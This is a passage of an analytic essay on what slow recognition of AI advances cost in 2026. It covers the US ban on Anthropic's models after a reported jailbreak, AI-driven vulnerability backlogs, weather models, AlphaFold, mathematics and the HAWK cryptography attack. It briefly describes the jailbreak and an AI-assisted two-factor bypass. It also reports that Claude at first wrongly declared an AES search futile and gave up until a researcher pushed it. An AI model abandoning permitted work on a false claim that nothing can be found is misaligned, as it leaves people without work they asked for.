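Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This put Anthropic on a par with foreign adversaries, as Bailey (2026) notes in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*. By early May, federal agencies were reportedly pressing for access to Mythos.

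On 5 May, Politico reported that the administration was circulating a 16-page draft executive order that included a system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that models capable of creating vulnerabilities might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides which medicines may be sold in the United States. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea, saying the government was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

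An executive order followed in early June, but it started only a voluntary process for developers to share their models with the government before release. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) attributes the softer approach to resistance from people aligned with Silicon Valley.

Less than two weeks later, the government took the much more drastic step of barring every foreign national from Anthropic's most powerful public model, Fable 5, and its most powerful cybersecurity model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the next day a well-known figure posted on X what they said was a jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards. Anthropic received the export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

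Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* says the directive did not itself require a general shutdown. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that sorting customers by nationality would have been impractical because many share the same cloud service. Stanciuc adds that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

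The government cited national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood the problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

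Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, every developer would have to stop releasing new ones.

The government still had some reason to worry. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level ability to the public would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built. As far as it knew, no other developer had built them either. The company later said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards and found them much stronger than those of any earlier model. An official who had read the 2 June statement and then seen a jailbreak a day after launch might still have wanted to stop and check.

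The two sides negotiated for two weeks. By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted cyber defenders, but Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models, and users began to regain access on 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The administration had also barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model over the same kind of risk, and it dropped that restriction at the end of June too.

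### Where did this leave other countries?

On 22 June, in the middle of the shutdown, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a warning about AI and hacking. The warning came 76 days after the Mythos announcement, so the five countries' recognition lag was at most about 11 weeks. The EU's lag for GPT-3 was at least 18 months.

The American directive made no exception for allies. On the day of the warning, citizens of the other four countries could not lawfully use the two models, whether they worked for a hospital in London or a bank in New York.

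Most countries had little direct access even before the ban. The 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. Everyone else had to rely on software makers to find and fix flaws. That works quite well for products such as Windows and Firefox, because the same patch protects a clinic in Nairobi and one in Chicago. But a tax system that a national government commissioned from a local firm gets no such help unless someone with a good model examines its code.

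These countries may not have long to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. On that forecast, attackers anywhere could have such a model between December 2026 and June 2027. A government cannot make a foreign company grant it access, but it can get its own agencies to install patches faster. It can also build enough expertise to be useful to developers. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and it probably would not have had that chance without years of testing models.

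### How much did the government lose sight of?

Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the administration was partly to blame for being caught off guard. A company that the government has labelled a security risk will find it hard to speak candidly to officials about its next model. The government also lost some of its own preparation when Trump, on his first day back in office in January 2025, revoked President Biden's executive order, under which work on testing models and sharing information had begun. Bailey thinks those ideas needed refinement, but that the administration was now rebuilding the same capacity in a hurry. In the first week of May, CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

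The designation alone probably explains little of the surprise. It came in March, at most five or six weeks before the announcement, and arose from a dispute over surveillance and weapons that officials might have had even if they had fully understood what AI could do to software. Any break in contact was also short. CAISI had an agreement with Anthropic, and the company says it worked with the US government on testing Fable 5 in the weeks before its release.

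The lost testing capacity is more serious, because almost 15 months passed between the revocation and Mythos. With more staff and closer ties to the laboratories, the government might have seen during 2025 that models were getting much better at finding flaws. How much that would have helped depends on what agencies would have done with the information.

They could at least have started patching faster. On 10 June 2026, two days before the ban, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive that gives US agencies as little as three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. According to Cornelißen, the deadline depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. None of this requires access to Mythos, and CISA could have written the same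 rule a year earlier. The directive is probably the best example of a protective measure that earlier recognition would have brought forward. The number of break-ins it would have prevented is unknown, and it covers only federal agencies.

### What did the shutdown cost?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the June ban as the kind of overreaction that follows from having no prepared process. When a new danger appears and the government has no standards for judging it, its only choices may be to clamp down or to accept the model as it is. They also worry that if nobody knows the standards, a company's fate may depend on how well it gets on with the White House.

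The late response most directly harmed Anthropic's customers, who lost both models for 19 days. The trusted group of defenders went without Mythos 5 for about two weeks, but Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, which its own code-scanning product used. The security loss was therefore the difference between using the best tool and the next best during that time. It was probably small, although it is hard to know which flaws defenders would have found with Mythos 5.

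Companies also had to prepare for similar orders in future. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A foreign business that had built its security work around an American model had now seen that the US government could end its access in an evening.

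If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what the jailbreak demonstrated, the ban protected nobody and was a false alarm about one jailbreak, even though the underlying hacking ability was real. If the government had undisclosed evidence of a more serious danger, the ban may have been justified. A prepared process would have helped in both cases. Testers could have compared the jailbroken model with its rivals before anyone shut it down, and officials could have restricted Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, while letting vetted defenders keep using Mythos 5. The government accepted a version of the second option two weeks later.

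It is less certain that earlier recognition would have produced such a process. By June hardly anyone in the administration denied the danger. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of AI alarm, had conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". But officials still disagreed about whether the government should license models, ask for voluntary cooperation or not intervene. With more time, they might have settled this, or they might have put it off until a crisis anyway. They also already had a process of sorts in the voluntary scheme, which was less than two weeks old when the Commerce Department sent its letter.

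Leicht and Phillips-Robins predict a further harm that would appear only later. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may hesitate to tell officials if it expects a ban in response, and the government would then lose time to prepare defences. One company's bad experience in June is not much evidence for this prediction, but the incentive is real, and it would work against the early visibility that Bailey wants.

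### Why did repairs fall behind?

By mid-November, people had catalogued more than twice as many vulnerabilities in 2026 as in all of 2025, when the total was 48,150. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had 100,222 on 13 November and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities.

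A longer catalogue of flaws is harmful when people cannot write, check or install the patches in time. Its length alone is not harmful, because most of these flaws were already in the software and defenders now know about them.

Microsoft shows how much a rich company can fix in code it controls. In October it released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in one day (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Its previous record for a whole year was 1,261, in 2020. In November it fixed another 1,093, which brought the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A year earlier it had been fixing around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Its customers then had to install the fixes, and security experts warned that the large batches were straining corporate security teams.

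Open-source software is in a harder position. Anyone may use or change its code, and large companies build on it, but often only a few volunteers maintain it. Anthropic searches this code for flaws and keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity reviewed the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Garrity called it a "staggering failure".

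*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the flaws. The lower figure above leaves out many fixes that the ledger does not mark as complete. The table gives the dashboard's figures for 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
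| Possible flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Flaws that the ledger marks as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of what Anthropic reported to them, or about 4% on a stricter count. Neither figure includes what Microsoft, Cisco and the other Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may help to explain the tone of its review. But even 12% is a poor result seven months after the launch.

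The table also shows that most of the backlog never reached a maintainer. Someone has to confirm that a possible flaw is real before it is worth a volunteer's time, and Anthropic did not have enough people to do this. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be valid, but the models often overstated how severe the flaws were. Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to an analysis that VulnCheck cites. If nearly every finding is rated as urgent, the ratings don't help maintainers decide what to fix first.

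Findings also become redundant while they wait. Between early September and early November, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. That wastes the original work but leaves the software safer. The delay would be much worse if an attacker found the flaw first.

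### Would an earlier start have helped with repairs?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks of lead time may have been all that defenders needed. That seems right for Mozilla, whose surge of fixes came in the first month, but too optimistic for other software. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner from the start, but it took five months, until September, to reach nearly 1,000 fixes in a month. Many open-source projects were still far behind in November.

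If a very large software company takes roughly five months to adapt, starting six months earlier would have been valuable. But Microsoft could not have searched its code in October 2025 with a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and weaker models would have found only some of the flaws. Earlier recognition would have helped most with work that does not depend on the latest model, such as hiring people to check reports, paying open-source maintainers and automating patch installation.

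Governments could have paid for much of that in 2025, and the money would not have been wasted even if AI had improved more slowly, since software had plenty of known flaws before Mythos. How much it would have achieved is less certain, because new reviewers need time to learn a codebase, and volunteers with full-time jobs may not want a second one, even a paid one. A few hundred extra reviewers would have reduced the backlog of more than 30,000 findings, but probably would not have cleared it.

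Disbelief cannot fully explain the backlog, because Anthropic recognised the advance immediately and still could not get its own backlog repaired quickly. It knew what Mythos could do before anyone outside the company, but it announced shorter disclosure deadlines only in November, and they take effect almost nine months after the Glasswing launch. By then it had serious findings that were still unpublished after its own 90-day deadline, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

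### Did attackers take advantage?

VulnCheck estimates that attackers have used about 1.4% of the new vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before their number surged. Flaws discovered by AI do not seem to be any more dangerous. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 1% of them had been used in attacks by July. In the same article, a VulnCheck researcher says that AI had so far helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Attackers have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, whereas the general rate would predict about six.

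Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, a steady share being exploited still means more attacks. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. The share could still rise, since many of the year's flaws have been public for less than the 80 days that attackers typically take to exploit one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that attackers used an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, as reported by Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. Zero-day attacks rose less, from 8 to 11 a month. Google clearly counts more narrowly than VulnCheck, so their figures should not be combined, but both suggest that the number of exploited flaws has grown. Neither source shows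 how much damage the attacks did or how many of the attackers used AI.

The share may be low partly because defenders had a head start. Mozilla fixed its security holes while Mythos was still private, and nobody can count the attacks that would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. The head start came from Anthropic's decision to hold back its own product, with little help from the government, and another developer might not have made that decision.

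One incident in 2026 came close to the feared scenario. In May, Google said it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have prevented that, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The flaw, in the login system of an open-source program, let an attacker get around two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included too many explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). That is reasonable evidence but not proof, since a person can write code in the same style.

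Earlier preparation could not have reduced the damage much in that case, because Google stopped the attack and told the maintainers about the flaw. But it might have made Google's intervention unnecessary. If somebody had paid for AI searches of widely used open-source programs in 2025, they might have found the flaw before the attacker did. The models of the time may not have been good enough to find it, though, and the maintainers would still have had to write the patch and get people to install it.

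The later cases are even less clear. Microsoft's October and November releases fixed about 2,500 flaws, two of which attackers were already using. The one fixed in October let attackers bypass a Windows security feature, and the one fixed in November was a spoofing bug in Outlook. If Microsoft had reached its autumn pace of repairs by the summer, it might have fixed both before anyone used them. But it is not known whether the attackers found them with AI, or whether an earlier search would have found those two among the thousands.

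## What has slow uptake of AI in science cost?

When scientists are slow to adopt an AI tool that works, the loss is a forecast that could have been better or a result that could have come sooner. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody is hacked or defrauded. Some of the delay is useful, because scientists spend it finding out whether the tool works. The avoidable losses so far look fairly small. Weather services spent most of their delay on testing, and in mathematics and laboratory work, the shortage of people and equipment to check results seems to have mattered more than disbelief.

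A simple estimate of the cost is:

cost = gain per use × uses per month × (months of delay − months that validation needed)

If a hospital takes 24 months to adopt a tool and a proper trial takes 18, only the other six months count as avoidable delay. The gain per use is measured against whatever people would otherwise have used, which may be another AI tool. If the trial finds a serious fault, the delay may have prevented more harm than it caused.

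### Weather forecasting

A traditional forecast starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere, assembled from satellite, balloon and ground measurements. A supercomputer uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how one snapshot tends to lead to the next, and makes a long forecast by using each prediction as the input for the next.

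Researchers published two early global models of this kind in February 2022. That November, *Pangu-Weather* (2022), from the Chinese company Huawei, introduced the first model with a good claim to match the best physics-based forecasts. *GraphCast* (2022), from Google DeepMind, followed a month later. Its model produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and, on 90% of 1,380 measures, beat the most accurate physics-based system that gives a single forecast.

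That physics-based system belonged to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. The main American service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

| Date | Event | Months since Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Huawei researchers publish Pangu-Weather | 0 |
| December 2022 | Google DeepMind publishes GraphCast | 1 |
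| July 2023 | ECMWF staff publish their own test of Pangu-Weather | 8 |
| February 2025 | ECMWF puts its first AI model into operation | 27 |
| July 2025 | ECMWF adds an AI ensemble | 32 |
| December 2025 | NOAA puts three AI-based models into operation | 37 |

ECMWF ran an experimental version of its model for about 18 of the 27 months. In the other nine it tested other people's models and built its own, so neglect can explain little of the whole period.

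The testing had a purpose. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first AI models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts that lacked the small-scale features of real weather. If a model trained to keep its average error low can't tell which of two places a storm will hit, it may predict moderate wind in both. Such a forecast can score well on average and still be a poor basis for a storm warning. Rain forecasts were also weak, but *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that they improved substantially once the developers added limits that keep the output physically possible.

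ECMWF (2025) reports that its AI model, which went into operation on 25 February 2025, beat the best physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. It also used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast, though the centre has not saved all of that energy because it still runs the older model alongside the new one. Representatives of its member states later noted that the AI forecasts were better on many measures and changed less from one run to the next. They also welcomed the test results that ECMWF had published to help users build trust.

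NOAA launched its AI weather models on 17 December 2025. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the model that gives a single forecast needs up to 99.7% less computing than its traditional counterpart and makes much smaller errors in cyclone tracks several days ahead, although the first version was worse at predicting how strong the storms would be. NOAA also launched an AI ensemble, which produces 31 forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* describes its skill as comparable to the existing ensemble's, using 9% of the computing. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports better early results, with useful forecasts reaching 18 to 24 hours further ahead. This is a large improvement, since physics-based forecasting has historically gained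 about one day per decade. A third system, which combines the AI ensemble with the physics-based one, consistently beat both.

NOAA took ten months longer than ECMWF, even though it had less to build. It made its model by further training one from Google DeepMind, as *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes. But NOAA was already running that model, GraphCast, in 2024. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024), which adapts GraphCast to Canadian data, cites those runs.

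This estimate makes the harsh assumption that all ten of those months were avoidable. A 2009 study by Jeffrey Lazo and colleagues put the value of weather forecasts to American households at $31.5 billion a year, or about $2.6 billion a month. If the new models raised that value by 1% (an invented figure), each month of delay cost about $26 million, and ten months cost about $260 million. But ECMWF had been giving away its AI forecasts since February 2025. If American forecasters could already get nine-tenths of the benefit from those, the loss falls to about $26 million. Although the dates are solid, the dollar amounts are guesswork. The free forecasts would reduce the loss whatever the true value of a forecast.

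### Why did biologists accept AlphaFold so quickly?

Proteins are long chains of molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. In November 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from the order of the molecules in the chain, almost as accurately as many experiments measure them. Biologists recognised the advance almost immediately.

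They could do so because they had agreed how to judge such a program long before a good one existed. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected newly measured protein structures, kept them secret, and asked research groups to predict them. Independent assessors then score the predictions. A program can't do well by memorising published answers, and its developers can't choose the test. AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

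Adoption was also easy and low-risk. In July 2021 the company released the code and a free database of over 350,000 predicted structures, which grew to more than 200 million a year later. Each prediction includes an estimate of how reliable each part is. A biologist can look up one protein and compare the prediction with data the laboratory already has, and a wrong prediction delays one project. A weather service has to produce a forecast several times a day for millions of people, and a bad one can leave a town without a warning. It makes sense that forecasters took longer, even though they also had good ways of scoring predictions.

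The longest wait for AlphaFold was the eight months between the contest and the program's release. Biologists already believed in the program but could not use it, so more confidence in it would not have helped them.

Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, uses AlphaFold as an example of solving a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up many others. Protein structure fits that description, but the later steps still take time. A predicted structure may suggest where a drug could bind, but somebody still has to make the drug and test it in animals and people. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has not accelerated drug discovery nearly as much as mathematics.

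### Mathematics after a false start

Mathematicians had a good reason to be sceptical in late 2025. That October Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in already published papers. Weil deleted the post within days.

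Finding forgotten papers is useful, and the announcement did little harm beyond embarrassment. But anyone who concluded from the episode that AI could not do original mathematics was out of date about seven months later. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Google's Gemini settled several other Erdős problems. In July Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be run in reverse.

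*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) discusses a batch of proofs that OpenAI released in October, including one of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, from 2002, says that for a certain kind of puzzle it is hard to tell whether almost all of the constraints can be satisfied or almost none. Computer scientists had spent two decades proving results of the form "if the conjecture is true, no fast method can do better than this". For example, a well-known method for splitting a network in two so as to cut as many links as possible guarantees about 88% of the best answer, and no fast method can guarantee more if the conjecture is true. The proof turned all of these conditional results into theorems.

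Slow uptake probably did little harm to mathematics here. The model behind the May result was internal to OpenAI, so an enthusiastic mathematician could not have used it any sooner than a sceptical one.

How long it takes to accept a result depends a lot on its form. Anyone with suitable software can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by direct calculation. Some of the October proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, but Gasarch reports that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and expects readable accounts to take time. AI can help write those accounts. Gasarch's co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

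### What does the HAWK attack mean for standards bodies?

The same mathematical ability is useful for breaking codes. In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new digital signature schemes that would stay secure against future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. One candidate, HAWK, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher who did not specialise in the field, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000.

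HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it from the competition, as the French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reported.

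Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack did the public no harm, though HAWK's designers and reviewers lost some years of work. NIST runs these competitions so that people will break weak candidates before anyone depends on them. Human reviewers have also found fatal flaws late. They broke another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop, after it had got through several rounds.

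Still, review by human experts alone now gives a standards body less assurance than it once seemed to. Two years without a successful attack used to be good evidence that a scheme was sound, but it is weaker evidence if a machine can find in 60 hours what the experts missed. NIST had 14 candidates in the second round of this competition, so spending $100,000 on an AI attack on each would have cost $1.4 million, far less than replacing a broken standard across the internet. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the $100,000 figure comes from a search that succeeded, and nobody knows how much unsuccessful searching should count as reassurance.

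Such a search can also stop too soon. Anthropic ran a second project on a weakened research version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In the first runs, Claude repeatedly said there was nothing to find because experts had already studied the cipher so thoroughly. A researcher told it, in effect, that models give up too easily on problems like this, and after a few more prompts it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A standards body that tried AI once and accepted the first answer would have wrongly concluded that AI had nothing to add.

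NIST could not have avoided the problem by adopting AI much earlier. According to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before. The competition's slow pace may have helped, since a faster competition might have approved HAWK before any model could find the flaw.

Standards already in use need the same attention. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reported on 1 December that Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, though NIST's current standards withstand it. That month OpenAI and Anthropic also confirmed that they had found the cryptographic weaknesses behind a National Security Agency warning, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026). Those weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards either.

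### Too many papers for the reviewers

Mythos took a week to find the attack on weakened AES. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Software maintainers already have more findings than people can check, and Anthropic expects the same to happen in academic cryptography.

Researchers in theoretical computer science publish mainly at conferences, and one of the most important is STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the rules are changing for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Submissions to two related conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%, and submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had risen from 20,000 to 60,000.

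STOC now limits each author to five submissions and publishes every paper with its authors' names. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, that is about 50 reviews for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about 24 at the old volume, though outside reviewers do some of them. The limit of five may have prevented a bigger rise, but it did not keep the total near 800.

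*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, supports some of the changes but raises concerns about others. The limit on submissions could hurt students whose supervisor writes many papers, and judging people on a video could hurt non-native English speakers. The people hurt may not have used AI at all.

Hiring committees have a similar problem because they have long used the number of papers as a rough sign of talent. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of those works more carefully, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Fortnow likes the proposal and asks why it took AI to make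 the field value quality over quantity.

STOC seems to have taken AI progress seriously. It had already tried giving authors AI feedback on their papers for its 2026 meeting, and it had published the new rules by September, about four months after the unit distance result. An extra year's notice might have let it recruit more reviewers and test the video rule on a smaller scale, but it would not have doubled the number of experts in computational complexity.

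### How much time does AI save scientists?

The best evidence across the sciences comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

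Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking, the net saving is a little over five hours.

The survey also found that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the later ones hold back the rest, so AI's effect on science as a whole will depend on investment in removing those bottlenecks.

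I would treat these results with some caution because the scientists came from online panels, which may attract heavy AI users, and they estimated their own savings. Google also sells AI. But a company advertising its product would have little reason to stress the backlogs, so I would not dismiss that finding because of Google's commercial interest.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern at OpenAI. In over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics, reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Speeding these up is worthwhile, but they are rarely the reason a project takes three years.

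Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, explains the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a task takes up a fraction p of a project and AI makes that task s times faster, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. Suppose that reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project, and AI makes them 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.9505 of its original time, a saving of just under 5%, and speeding up those tasks further could not save more than 5%.

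### Would faster recognition have helped?

Being a year late to use AI for generating hypotheses does almost no harm to a laboratory that can test ten a month and already has more than ten waiting. If it had started a year earlier and generated ten extra hypotheses a month, it would now have 120 more waiting but would have tested the same number.

Earlier adoption would have helped if AI had improved the choice of what to test. Suppose 10% of the laboratory's ideas turn out to be right, and AI could raise this to 15%. The laboratory would then make 18 discoveries a year instead of 12 with the same equipment. These figures are invented, and the survey doesn't contain real ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering.

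One well-known case suggests that the gain from using AI in science could be large. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working with colleagues to find out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Penadés put the question in 2024 to Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes hypotheses. It produced five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's own unpublished answer first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years. But Co-Scientist did not exist when the team began, so slow uptake did not cause the delay. Parts of the answer were also already in papers that the team had published along the way, and someone would still have had to do the experiments that showed which of the five explanations was right.

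Earlier recognition might have done more good by getting funders to pay for testing. A research council that in 2022 expected a flood of hypotheses could have started building shared laboratories and training technicians, and some of that capacity would be ready by now. Buying robots would not have been enough. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive.

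Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (January 2025) noted that mathematics journals already struggled to find qualified referees for long, specialised proofs, and expressed hope that AI would soon translate proofs into a form that Lean could check. Journals that had invested in this straight away would have been better prepared for the proofs of 2026. Referees would still have had to decide which results mattered, but could have spent less time looking for mistakes.

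Fields that can test ideas on a computer have the most to lose from doubting AI advances, because they don't have to wait for laboratory experiments to benefit from them. Weather forecasting is one such field, since every forecast can be checked against the actual weather within days. Even there, faster uptake may have a drawback that the simple estimate leaves out. About half of the scientists in the survey said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so a field that adopted it earlier might have spent the extra time on less ambitious questions.

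## Could these advances have been recognised sooner?

A delay is avoidable only from the date when the public evidence was good enough to act on, and people can disagree about that date. EU governments took 31 months after the GPT-3 paper to accept that general-purpose AI needed some duties of its own. If the paper was good enough evidence, all 31 months were avoidable. If governments could reasonably have waited for the warnings researchers sent to Brussels in August 2021, 16 months were avoidable. If nobody could have known before ChatGPT was released, the avoidable delay was six days.

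### Signals and noise

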